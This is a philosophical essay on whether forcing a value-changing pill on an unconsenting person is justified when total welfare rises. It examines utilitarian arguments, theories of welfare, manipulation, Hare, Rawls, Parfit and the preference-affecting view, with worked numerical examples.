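# Changing an agent's values without consent when more welfare results

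## The case: values changed without consent, more welfare afterwards

Changing someone's values without their consent becomes a hard case in ethics when the change increases total welfare. The person ends up content and has no wish to go back. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much welfare they produce, seem bound to approve. Objectors appeal to the lack of consent, to what the person used to care about, or to doubts about whether the person afterwards is still the same one. The dispute draws on theories of welfare, the ethics of manipulation, and population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

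An agent's values, as the term is used here, are the lasting desires, attachments and moral commitments by which the agent ranks lives and outcomes. Examples include love for one's children and a conviction that lying is wrong. Losing a passing want, such as a craving for coffee, does not change an agent's values. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

Consent is permission that a competent, informed and uncoerced person gives beforehand, so sincere approval after the change does not count. Consent is missing whether the person refused or was never asked. Slipping a drug into someone's drink and forcing it down their throat are both done without consent, though the second also overrides a refusal.

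### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined himself married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone then offers him a pill. It works at once, costs nothing, and wipes out all of those desires. In their place he will want casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he has an assurance that his lifetime total of satisfaction will be higher for it. (If a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, Arneson thought, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.)

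Michael St. Jules, who writes on welfare and population ethics, later reworked the example so that the man ends up with a single consuming desire, to learn more about the world. He leaves his spouse, friends and career, lives modestly on savings or undemanding work, and spends his days happily reading science.

St. Jules adds several stipulations, each of which rules out an easy answer. The man's life is already happy and would stay happy without the pill, so the case differs from curing depression. His beliefs afterwards are accurate, so he is not living in an illusion. He gains on every general measure of how he feels about his life, including pleasure and the overall satisfaction of his desires, so nobody can object that the gain is on the wrong measure. The gain also outweighs whatever he loses through the frustration of his old desires, so there is still a net gain after counting that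 loss. One can count the losses to his abandoned spouse and friends separately, assume that his gain exceeds them, or imagine that they get similar pills and stop missing him.

Arneson's character decides for himself whether to take the pill. St. Jules then considers a man who has refused it but could be forced to take it. St. Jules expects most utilitarians to say that, side effects aside, one should in principle force him, though he thinks the pill would make such a man worse off.

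### The forced pill in numbers

In this case, a woman has 240 units of welfare ahead of her. She is competent and has refused a pill that she knows would replace her values. Someone makes her take it anyway. Three versions of the case differ in who ends up with the welfare.

In version one she gets all the extra welfare. Her new life yields 320 units, minus 30 because what she used to value is thwarted, which leaves 290. In version two she ends up with 240, the same as she would have had without the pill, and other people gain 50. For example, the pill might turn a keen gardener into an equally keen hospital volunteer. In version three her new life is harder than her old one, so she falls to 200, and the people she now works for gain 90.

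| | Her welfare | Gain to others | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pill | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Version one | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Version two | 240 | 50 | 290 |
| Version three | 200 | 90 | 290 |

The total is her welfare plus any change in everyone else's, compared with what theirs would have been without the pill. It includes every effect on welfare, such as her fear beforehand, her friends' distress, and any loss of trust if the story gets out.

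Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that yields the largest sum of welfare, whoever receives it. A total utilitarian therefore has no reason to rank any version above another, but has reason to prefer each of them to leaving her alone, because each adds 50 units of welfare. In the traditional formula, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell states it, an act is right when it produces at least as much value as anything else the agent could do at the time. If a good conversation would have brought the woman to a life worth 295, forcing the pill on her would therefore be wrong on the utilitarian view too. The example tests that view only if the choice is between the pill and nothing.

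Comparing the numbers also requires the large assumption that her welfare can be measured on the same scale as other people's, and her life under the old values on the same scale as her life under the new. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both rejected comparisons of welfare between persons, and the doubt might well extend to a single person before and after so drastic a change. But this does little to help the pill's opponents, because if 240 and 290 can't be ranked, her welfare gives no reason either to force the pill on her or to stop somebody else from doing it.

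### Harm, outcome and wrongness

People who argue about cases like this often confuse three questions: whether the change is worse for her, whether the outcome is better overall, and whether the act is wrong. Her lack of consent is a reason to think the act wrong, but by itself it shows nothing about whether her life went worse. The fact that she is happier now bears on whether she benefited, but it doesn't settle whether anybody was entitled to change her values.

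The versions of the forced pill help separate the question of whether the pill harms her from the questions of whether the outcome is better and whether the act is right. If we accept the numbers, she gains 50 in version one, breaks even in version two and loses 40 in version three, while the total improves by the same amount each time. So a utilitarian can grant that the pill harms her in version three and still call the outcome better and the act right. An opponent of the pill can accept everything in the table for version one and still call the act wrong because it violates a constraint, a moral rule that holds even when breaking it would have the better outcome. A different opponent denies that the 290 is really hers, or really welfare. On this view, the pill does not produce a better outcome in version one.

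The fact that a change is better for her doesn't entail that it is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, and that a person could hold a thoroughly elitist view of what makes lives go well while forbidding all paternalistic interference. The value of the whole outcome doesn't follow automatically from her welfare either. In version three, someone who gives priority to the worse off will want to know whether the people who gain 90 were doing worse than she was.

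An act can be wrong overall or only "pro tanto wrong". *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, a paper on the ethics of influence, uses this philosophers' term for an act that is impermissible unless some stronger reason defeats the case against it. Nearly everyone would call forcing a pill on an unwilling person pro tanto wrong, including, I suspect, most utilitarians in their daily lives.

 That still leaves room to disagree about whether 50 units are enough to justify it.

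### What welfare consists in

Whether the pill is worse for her depends partly on what makes any life go well. Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three kinds in 1984. His classification became standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a different, more expansive one.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham measured experiences by their duration and intensity. J. S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Bentham would say that her life is better in version one because it contains more pleasure. On this view, thwarted values don't harm her unless she feels the loss, so the 30 units would have to stand for actual distress. A follower of Mill would first ask what she now enjoys, and might not count Arneson's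 trade of philosophy for television as an improvement. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the machine could give someone the experience of writing a great novel without any novel being written. That objection doesn't apply to the pill, because St. Jules's reader really is reading.

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the thing she wants happens, whether or not she feels anything when it does. Here the 30 units reflect the fact that she wanted her marriage to last and it ended. If the theorist counts every desire and simply adds up the fulfilled ones over a whole life, the new desires can outweigh the old. Yu discusses a milder form of this problem, called prudential neutrality, in *Hidden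 Desires*. The theory seems to imply that a person looking after her own interests should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that. In version one the replacement comes out 50 units ahead, so the theory seems to recommend it.

Some desire theorists give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, so the woman's refusal of the pill can count heavily. But after the pill she also has desires about her life as a whole. Other desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This restriction is meant for cases like the orphan monk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who grew up sheltered and chooses the monastery over work as a cook or gardener because he has no conception of either. The woman, unlike him, knows what she is turning down.

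Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because she enjoys or wants them. They can say that Arneson loses something when he loses Sam, however he feels about it later. St. Jules's version is less clear for them, because the man who gives up his friends gains a great deal of knowledge. Some also list autonomy, which means roughly living one's own life by one's own reflection. On that view, forcing the change itself lowers his welfare, and the figure of 290 must already include that loss.

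The problem remains under other theories of welfare. Imagine a contented, idle man who cares for nobody and doesn't want to learn anything. If objective-list theories are right, a pill that made him love his friends and his books would raise his welfare, but he might still refuse it. Only a theory that gives less weight to the satisfaction of implanted values would avoid such cases, and it would have to justify doing so.

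### Persuasion and bypassing

People change one another's minds all the time without anyone thinking it sinister, so how the pill works must matter to the objection. Some changes of mind leave values alone. Suppose a clerk is thinking of quitting his job to paint. Success would be worth 20 to him, failure −10, and staying put 0. He puts his chance of success at 30 per cent, so the expected value of leaving is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and he stays. A friend then shows him good evidence that the chance is really 60 per cent. The expected value of leaving rises to 8, and he leaves, although his values are exactly the same as before.

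A drug could also get the clerk to leave the office. If it doubled the value he places on success, from 20 to 40, and the odds stayed at 30 per cent, the expected value of leaving would be 5. His departure would look the same from outside as the one his friend brought about, but the drug would have changed what he wanted rather than what he believed.

Persuasion can change values as well as beliefs, so it differs from the pill in more than whether it changes beliefs or desires. A hunter who reads an argument about animal pain may come to think hunting wrong, which changes one of his moral commitments. But he used his own judgement, and he could have checked the argument, answered it, or thrown the book away. The pill bypasses that judgement and would work equally well on someone with an excellent reply to every argument for taking it.

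Many cases between these are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. In one of its examples, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about preferring some course of action. If the action is seriously immoral, the guilt may be appropriate, and perhaps Irving isn't manipulating her. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) treats manipulation as a form of power by which one person gets another to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. He says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is important and difficult.

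The forced pill is at the far end of this range. A robber who threatens his victim coerces her, but he relies on the values she already has and doesn't change them. She hands over the money because she wants to live, and she still wants the money back. Forcing the pill on the woman may also take threats or physical force, but once she has swallowed it, it changes her values without her cooperation, and afterwards she doesn't want her old values back.

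A change of values can bypass a person's reasoning even if they consent to it, as when a man asks his doctor for a drug to kill his desire to gamble. An argument engages a person's reasoning, but hardly anyone asks permission before offering one. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* argues that even rational persuasion can wrong people. Still, if the lack of prior permission were enough to make a change of values wrong, the author who talked the hunter out of hunting would have wronged him. Anyone who objects to the forced pill on grounds of consent therefore has to explain why this kind of change needs permission when an argument does not. The obvious candidate is that she had no chance to answer back.

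## The utilitarian case for making the change

The utilitarian argument for forcing the pill on the woman is short. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, split utilitarianism into three claims, and these supply the argument's first three premises:

1. How good an outcome is depends only on the welfare of the people in it.
2. Welfare adds up, and a unit of it counts the same whoever gets it.
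3. An act is right if no other available act has a better outcome.
4. Forcing the pill on her leads to a total of 290 units, leaving her alone leads to 240, and there is no other option.

It follows that forcing the pill on her is right. (*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction, has four elements instead of three because it lists impartiality separately from adding up.)

Consent doesn't appear in any of the premises. Premise 1 leaves it out of the value of the outcome, and under premise 3 only outcomes make acts right or wrong, so a utilitarian doesn't have to claim that consent is worthless. Consent can still matter through its effects, but the 240 and the 290 already include those. Sen and Williams object that on this view one can judge an action without knowing "who is doing what to whom", as long as one knows how it affects total welfare. They compare individuals'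 role in the calculation to that of petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. A utilitarian could answer that people matter a great deal on this view, since the only thing that counts is how their lives go.

The three versions of the case rely on premise 2 to different degrees. Versions two and three require adding one person's welfare to another's, which many philosophers reject. Version one adds up welfare only within the woman's own life, where 320 minus 30 is more than 240. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* describes this kind of adding as widely accepted, and gives the example of a visit to the dentist, which is worth the pain because it prevents worse pain later. Nobody else loses anything in version one either, so it avoids the objection that no one should have to bear losses for other people's gains. Version one is therefore the utilitarian's best case. Its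 weak point is that the woman doesn't want her new life until the pill makes her want it, whereas the dentist's patient wants healthy teeth both before and after the visit.

### Changing the world or changing the desire

If welfare consists in satisfied desires, we can increase it either by changing the world to fit what people want or by changing what they want to fit the world. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, observes that utilitarians usually have the first method in mind. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we get her an apple, and if Ben is starving, we feed him. But the instruction to maximise satisfied desires doesn't favour that method. We would do as well by making Ann prefer her banana and, alarmingly, we might do as well by making Ben want to die.

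Zinke calls "radical preference-directed utilitarianism", the view that satisfaction counts only when it comes from changing desires, a nonstarter, since getting Ann the apple is plainly good if it frustrates nobody else. She also rejects the opposite extreme, on which only the desires people already have count. She gives the example of a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will fix. Zinke thinks the parents should try to interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps introduce her to punk. By the same reasoning, the daughter should adapt her own desires, and Zinke cites the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who defends that idea in a similar case. Zinke herself holds liberal preference utilitarianism, on which satisfaction counts equally whether it comes from fulfilling existing desires or changing them.

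The woman might object that she wants nobody to tamper with her desires. Zinke answers that one can remove this desire first, so that changing the others no longer violates it. This seems inadequate for the forced pill, because removing the desire is itself tampering, and the woman still objects when it starts. But Zinke also considers a desire that forbids its own removal, and replies that other satisfactions can outweigh it. They do in version one, where she still comes out 50 units ahead if the 30 units include the frustration of her refusal.

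Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied desire and creates very strong desires for whatever happens to be the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, people on the machine strongly want that to be true. Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we should all plug in, and plug in everyone else. Zinke finds this hard to accept and suggests that we satisfy the desires people have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This rule would let the parents distract their daughter but forbid the forced pill, because the woman's old life was going well by her own standards. Zinke doubts that a utilitarian can justify such a rule, though. The natural reasons for it, such as the woman's autonomy, have nothing to do with how much desire is satisfied.

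Hedonists can dismiss the machine example because satisfying a desire about fish may bring no pleasure. But a drug that makes people enjoy whatever they have raises the same problem for them.

### Attachment to the way things are

After the pill, the woman would not want to go back, and utilitarians can treat that as evidence in their favour. Perhaps she refused the pill only because she was used to the life she had.

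In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) collect evidence that people overvalue what they already have. Researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though one would expect half to have received the gift they liked less. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, 60.2 per cent of those with a very reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

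Bostrom and Ord devised their test with the enhancement of human intelligence in mind. It applies to anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences. If they also think that decreasing it would not have good ones, they owe an explanation of why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, since it would be quite a coincidence if the present level happened to be the best. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

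They also give a stronger test, the double reversal. In it, poison in the water is about to lower everybody's intelligence, and people take a permanent therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison clears, and intelligence starts to rise above its old level. Surely nobody would put the poison back to prevent this. But the outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poison in the water, so it is hard to maintain that taking it in that case would have had bad consequences.

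The test fits version two fairly well, where the pill makes a gardener care more about strangers in hospital. If it wouldn't be better for her to care slightly less about strangers than she does now, we need a reason to think that caring slightly more would be worse. We can also imagine that an infection threatens to dull her concern for others, and that she takes a drug that permanently offsets it. If she then recovers from the infection and ends up kinder than she was before, hardly anyone would want to reinfect her.

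But the reversal test gives less support to the forced pill than a utilitarian might hope. Bostrom and Ord apply it only to the consequences of a change, and leave open whether there are constraints on bringing the change about. The test also requires a quantity that can go up or down by degrees, and they concede that its verdict is less definite when the change is very large. Replacing a marriage, career and set of friends with another set of concerns isn't a small change in degree.

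They also don't treat every attachment as a bias. They say the students may simply have grown fond of their mugs, and that such fondness may be neither inappropriate nor irrational. A woman who refuses the pill because she loves her husband hasn't necessarily misjudged anything. The test applies better to onlookers who insist that the outcome would be worse.

The evidence about mugs also poses a problem for the utilitarian. The students with chocolate kept their chocolate, so if attachment to the status quo discredits the woman's refusal, it should discredit her later contentment just as much. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, imagines a second pill that undoes the first. The man would be back with his spouse and his mountain bike, would remember everything, and could judge that taking the first pill had been a mistake.

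The utilitarian also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being biased. We welcome many changes of taste that nobody chose. People move to a city for work and come to love it, or they have a child and stop caring about the career they had planned. Bostrom and Ord mention growing up, which changes a person profoundly and which nobody thinks is bad for the child. If we are glad of these changes because they turn out well, it may seem arbitrary to object to a pill with equally good results.

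Being glad that something happened doesn't give anyone permission to make it happen, though. A man who loses his job may find a career he likes far better, and his friends can be glad for him, but none of them was entitled to get him sacked. The utilitarian will agree that they shouldn't have, on the grounds that such meddling usually turns out badly.

### Why a utilitarian would respect a refusal

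A utilitarian can give several indirect reasons for respecting consent, which depend on the welfare it protects. The intervener could be wrong, since he has to predict how the woman's life would go with values she has never had, and she probably knows better than he does what her present life is worth. St. Jules adds that violating consent undermines trust and cooperation. A patient who thinks her doctor might improve her values will stop going to the doctor. Interveners could also abuse the practice, since anyone who wants a docile wife or a cheap worker can say that the pill is for her own good, and may even believe it. And people who know that others may change their values have reason to be afraid, even if nobody ever does it to them.

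How much the risk of error matters depends on how much welfare could be gained or lost. Suppose that forcing the pill on her gains 50 units if the intervener is right about her and loses 150 if he is wrong. If *p* is his chance of being right, the expected gain is 50*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 0.75. The expected result is a gain of 10 units at 80 per cent and a loss of 10 at 70 per cent. In general, the chance of success has to exceed the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain.

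That calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. If fear and lost trust reduce other people's welfare by 10 units whether or not he is right, he must be more than 80 per cent likely to be right to justify the act. If they reduce it by 30 units, he must be more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A reduction of 50 units would cancel the entire gain, so even certainty wouldn't justify the act.

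This gives much protection only if the loss is larger than the gain. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to leave things as they are, because the results may also be better than expected. The case against intervening depends on the expected losses exceeding the expected gains. They plausibly often do when someone's life is already happy, since her friends, skills and home all suit the values she has. But if we swap the figures, so that success gains 150 and failure loses 50, the intervener needs only a little more than a 25 per cent chance of success, before counting the effects on others.

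### Hare's two levels

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people shouldn't reason this way most of the time, so even a conscientious utilitarian might not apply the formula whenever somebody's values look improvable. *Richard Hare*, a profile of him, describes his distinction between an intuitive level of moral thinking, where we follow everyday principles such as not stealing, and a critical level, where we use what is in effect utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to have. The everyday principles are more than rules of thumb, because people learn them as children and break them only with what Hare calls the "greatest repugnance".

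A rule against changing people's values without consent is a good candidate for the intuitive level. Suppose ten people each feel 90 per cent sure that the pill will help someone, but are overconfident, as most people are when they want to change someone else's character. Each has only a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the pill gains 50 units of welfare when they are right and loses 150 when they are wrong, each expects an average gain of 30. But if seven are right and three are wrong, they gain 350 units and lose 450, which leaves the world 100 units worse off than if all ten had obeyed a flat prohibition. An exception for people who feel sure wouldn't prevent this loss, because all ten feel sure.

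Hare's theory also lets utilitarians explain why the forced pill seems so repellent. *Moral Thinking*, a London Review of Books review of his book of the same name, reports that he believed utilitarianism, properly understood, underlies our common moral intuitions. On his account, we recoil out of a habit that is useful in a world where meddlers are fallible and self-interested. The thought experiment removes the fallibility, but we still have the habit. Only someone like Hare's imaginary "archangel", who always thinks critically and never errs, could know that the figures were 240 and 290.

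McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people must resort to critical thinking very often. A relative who could change a miserable, stubborn man with a pill would face a conflict between a rule to relieve suffering and a rule to leave his values alone. If she must calculate which choice produces more welfare whenever such rules conflict, the rule against changing his values gives little protection in just the cases where the pill is tempting. A utilitarian could rank the rules beforehand, putting consent above relief, but would have to be sure that this ranking did more good than the alternatives.

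Sen and Williams have a different worry, about how one person or one society can hold both levels at once. Someone who knows that her horror at forced changes is only a useful device may find it hard to keep feeling it. Splitting the levels between people avoids that problem but produces what Sen and Williams call "Government House utilitarianism", in which a governing few think in utilitarian terms while everyone else keeps the rules. The few could then decide when to make exceptions, and would have every reason to do so quietly.

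### Rawls on bare persons

John Rawls's objection, from his essay in the Sen and Williams volume, concerns what people would have to be like for utilitarian comparisons to work. He considers a society that publicly ranks everyone's situation by a single function, *u*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the goods a person holds and *y* is the person's own features, including desires, abilities and character. All the citizens accept the ranking. A citizen who wants a higher place but can't get more goods therefore has to change *y*, that is, what she wants and what she is like.

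Rawls calls such citizens "bare persons". They are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and will give up attachments and loyalties whenever doing so promises more satisfaction overall. He thinks real people are different, and imagines a society where some love contemplating nature and caring for it, while others love risk and rivalry. The two groups could not agree on a standard for ranking their ways of life, because each judges from within its own commitments. Treating them as if they shared one standard leaves out what makes each person's life their own.

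A bare person would have taken the pill without being forced, because it would give her 290 units instead of 240. The woman's refusal therefore shows that she isn't a bare person, yet the utilitarian proposes to treat her according to a ranking she doesn't share.

Utilitarians can reply that their standard is for judging outcomes, and that people don't have to think about it in daily life. People who love their friends wholeheartedly probably have better lives than people who would replace them if better ones came along, so a utilitarian has good reason to want a world without bare persons. Rawls grants that his considerations don't show utilitarianism to be false or incoherent. Arneson, who came up with the original pill example, isn't convinced by Rawls's case for measuring people's situations by social goods instead of welfare. But he adds in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of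 political liberalism* that it doesn't follow that we should maximise welfare alone.

The reply gives a reason why it is good for the woman to have deep attachments, but no reason why she should keep the ones she has. After taking the pill, she may be as devoted to her new concerns as she was to her husband, so a utilitarian who values devotion for what it adds to a life would see no loss. This is what St. Jules means when he says that everything becomes replaceable. He notes that the same reasoning would in principle allow killing people and replacing them with happier ones.

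### Whether indirect reasons explain the wrong

Indirect reasons explain more than critics sometimes allow. If an intervener acts on a 60 per cent chance of being right and the change turns out well, a utilitarian can still condemn him for taking a risk with the agent's life that wasn't worth taking, much as we condemn a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. So a utilitarian needn't approve of every forced change that turns out well.

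Indirect reasons have trouble explaining why the act is wrong once the risks are removed. Suppose the intervener has excellent evidence, nobody will ever find out, and he will never do it again. Then there is no lost trust, no public fear, and hardly any chance of error. If indirect reasons were the whole explanation, the wrongness should fade as each of these is removed, and eventually disappear. But to many people the act seems just as wrong as before, and the secrecy, if anything, makes it worse.

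For a utilitarian, a large enough possible gain can justify the change just as certainty can. If the possible loss stays at 150 units but success would bring 5,000, the intervener needs only a 3 per cent chance of being right. He would almost certainly ruin part of her life, against her clearly stated wishes, and the expected gain would still be positive. Her refusal therefore protects her least when someone believes he can benefit her greatly.

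Hare's followers can say that our intuitions about cases with perfect secrecy and huge gains deserve little weight, because we acquired them in a world that has neither. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuitions, but it doesn't show that changing the agent's values would be right. To show that, utilitarians still need the premises of their argument.

Lost trust and public fear also mostly harm other people. The woman's own complaint is about what the intervener did to her, and she could make it even if nobody else heard of the case. The risk of error does concern her, but a correct prediction backed by good evidence completely removes that objection, and she may feel that her own complaint still stands.

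## The view that new desires cannot make up for the loss of old ones

The utilitarian argument depends on the claim that the woman has 290 units of welfare if someone forces the pill on her and 240 if nobody does. Some philosophers would deny this. They think version one, in which she gets all the extra welfare herself, doesn't benefit her and probably harms her. If they are right, even a utilitarian has no reason to force the pill on her, and one can object to doing so without mentioning consent.

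### Parfit's drug

Derek Parfit described a simpler case in 1984. He tells you he will improve your life, then injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you wake with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you go without the drug for an hour. You never will, because he gives you an ample supply. The injections aren't pleasant either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

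You would presumably refuse this, and if he went ahead you would always regret it. But Parfit pointed out that he has benefited you according to "summative theories", the versions of the desire-satisfaction theory that count every desire and add up the results. Suppose your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5 and each morning's desire has a strength of 10. Even if we subtract 5 units for the frustrated wish every day, you gain a net 5 units a day for the rest of your life.

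Parfit contrasted these with "global" theories, which count only a person's preferences about her life, or some stretch of it, as a whole. You prefer life without the drug to life as an addict, and you still would after years of injections. Your desire for this morning's injection isn't about your life as a whole, so it doesn't count.

The global solution, which appeals to preferences about one's life as a whole, deals with the drug case because the addict never comes to prefer being an addict. But the woman who is forced to take the pill comes to prefer her new life as a whole, so a global theorist must weigh one global preference against another. St. Jules notes in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that the global solution fails here, because he stipulates that the new preferences gain more than the old ones lose.

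The drug example also doesn't count against hedonism, because nothing in it adds pleasure. The forced pill does add pleasure, so anyone who denies that it benefits her has to discount new enjoyments as well as new desires. St. Jules is willing to discount both, because he counts enjoying something as one way of caring about it.

### Faith and the pill

The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives the example of Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, which she would pass, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a pilot. Dorsey thinks that taking the pill would be imprudent and that, for her own sake, Faith ought to become an astronaut.

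Yet Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, so he needs to explain why she shouldn't be indifferent. He answers that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the agent performs that act. Faith will care about staying a pilot only if she takes the pill, so staying a pilot gives her no reason to take it. She already cares about becoming an astronaut, so that goal gives her a reason to take the tests.

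The same principle seems to apply to someone who acts on another person's behalf. Suppose the pill in version one makes the woman love reading science. The person forcing it on her points to the happy years of reading ahead of her. But she will care about those years of reading only because of the pill, so on Dorsey's principle they are no reason to give it to her.

This doesn't yet show that the pill would make Faith worse off, because Dorsey is discussing reasons for action and accepts the ordinary way of measuring welfare. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, finds Dorsey's position paradoxical because it implies that doing what would make you best off can be a mistake from the point of view of your own interests. He notes that a view described by Henry Sidgwick also leads to Dorsey's verdict. On that view, a person's future is good for her to the extent that she would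 want it now if she foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences, so Faith is better off as an astronaut.

Yu tries to reach the verdict without changing the theory of welfare or the theory of reasons. People tend to want to keep the ambitions that make them who they are, to avoid having drugs alter their minds, and to live meaningful lives. Readers probably assume that Faith wants these things too, though Dorsey doesn't mention it. Suppose her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut then scores 8. Taking the pill scores 5 for being a contented pilot, minus 3 for losing the ambition, which makes 2. If the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, taking it scores 5, which is still less than 8. The two options tie only if the desire to be rid of the ambition has a strength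 of 6, and Yu accepts that neither option would then be more in her interests.

This is a sensible account of many real choices, but it doesn't apply to the woman in version one. The 30 units already include the frustration of any hidden desires she has, and she still has more welfare with the pill.

### The preference-affecting view

We can conclude that version one harms her only if we change what counts as a benefit. On the preference-affecting view, it is good to satisfy the desires people have but neutral to create new satisfied desires. Brian Barry drew this distinction in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), in response to Rawls's complaint about bare persons. Barry thought this complaint assumes that utilitarians want as many satisfied desires as possible. They could instead want people to get what they actually want, in which case utilitarians have no reason to give people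 different desires.

The view is modelled on a position in population ethics. Jan Narveson held that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". St. Jules applies the idea to desires within a single life, and credits Barry, Krister Bykvist (1996) and Dietz (2023). Bykvist has also written on comparing lives led under different preferences.

To apply this view to version one, suppose for simplicity that all 240 units come from desires the woman has now. If nobody interferes, those desires yield 240 units. If she takes the pill, they yield −30. The 320 units come entirely from desires that the pill creates, so they don't count in its favour. On this view, the pill makes her 270 units worse off, and would do so even if her new life yielded 3,200 units instead of 320.

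The preference-affecting view requires her old desires to count against the pill even after she has lost them. Heathwood describes a rival theory on which getting what you want benefits you only while you still want it. On this theory, the end of her marriage can't harm her once she has stopped caring about it, except through whatever she suffered in between. Defenders of the preference-affecting view have to reject this theory, and not everyone will want to. But many people think a man's wishes about his funeral matter after he is dead, when he no longer wants anything.

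On this view, the pill is bad for her because she loves her husband and would lose him, not because she refuses it. It would also be bad for a woman who loves her husband and has never heard of such pills, if somebody slipped one into her drink. St. Jules allows that a man might care more about being happy than about his spouse, friends and career put together. The pill could benefit him, since it gives him what he already wants most. Arneson thought that we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident, but on the preference-affecting view we should usually be sad.

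There is also a compromise, which St. Jules mentions and rejects. We could let created satisfaction count for something but require a larger gain before it outweighs what the person loses. One simple way to do this is to count it at a fraction of its full value. In version one, the pill then benefits her only if 320 times the fraction, minus 30, is more than 240, which means that the fraction has to be above 0.84. So even a discount of one sixth is enough to make the pill bad for her. But a discount doesn't protect her from larger gains. If created satisfaction counts for half, the pill benefits her once her new life yields more than 540 units. St. Jules thinks that even this compromise imposes too much on people. (Chappell also favours a discount, but bases it on how far the pill makes her a different person.)

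### Treating people as they would have us treat them

St. Jules argues for the view from a variant of the golden rule, sometimes called the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. If we force the pill on the woman, we treat her in a way she very much doesn't want, though she will approve later. If we leave her alone, we treat her as she wants at every point in her life. The desires that would have led her to approve of the pill never exist, so we aren't ignoring them.

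A utilitarian might say that she is neglecting her future desires, like a young man who won't save for his old age. St. Jules agrees that people are often wrong about what is good for them, because they misjudge consequences, give too little weight to what they will want later, or overlook some of their feelings. But the young man will want the money when he is old whether or not he saves, while the woman will want to spend her days reading science only if she takes the pill. If she refuses it, she isn't neglecting any desire she will have.

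That is a real difference between the two cases, but it also limits the argument. Suppose she would spend years in misery without the pill and come to wish somebody had forced it on her. Then the desires she would have without the pill count in favour of it, and St. Jules finds it plausible that the pill would be better for her. The argument therefore gives much less protection to someone who would regret refusing treatment than to someone whose life goes well by their own standards.

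A commenter on the essay raised a problem about timing. If we should treat people as they would have us treat them, we need to know at what time their wishes count. If we go by what they want when we decide, we have to ignore changes that are coming anyway. If a girl dislikes music now but is bound to love the cello next year, her uncle would have no reason to put a cello aside for her while it is cheap. Suppose instead that we go by what they would want over the rest of their lives if we did nothing, and that the woman is about to eat the pill because she thinks it's a sweet. If we do nothing, she will spend the rest of her life glad that she took it, so apparently we shouldn't warn her.

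St. Jules replied that he wasn't wholly committed to the rule. His main point is that adding a desire is different from weighing desires that somebody has or will have anyway. This suggests we can avoid both problems by going by the desires that will exist whatever we do. The girl will love the cello in any case, so her uncle has a reason to buy it. The woman's love for her husband exists whether or not we warn her, but her love of reading science will exist only if we don't, so we should warn her.

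### Present, necessary and actual desires

The necessitarian form of the preference-affecting view counts only the desires that will exist whatever we do. The presentist form counts only the desires that people have now, so it leaves out the girl's future love of the cello. On both forms, the forced pill is bad for the woman, but her loss may be less than the full 270 units, because some of the 240 would come from desires that she hasn't formed yet and would form only if left alone. If those account for 60 units, the desires that count yield 180 without the pill and −30 with it, so the pill makes her 210 units worse off.

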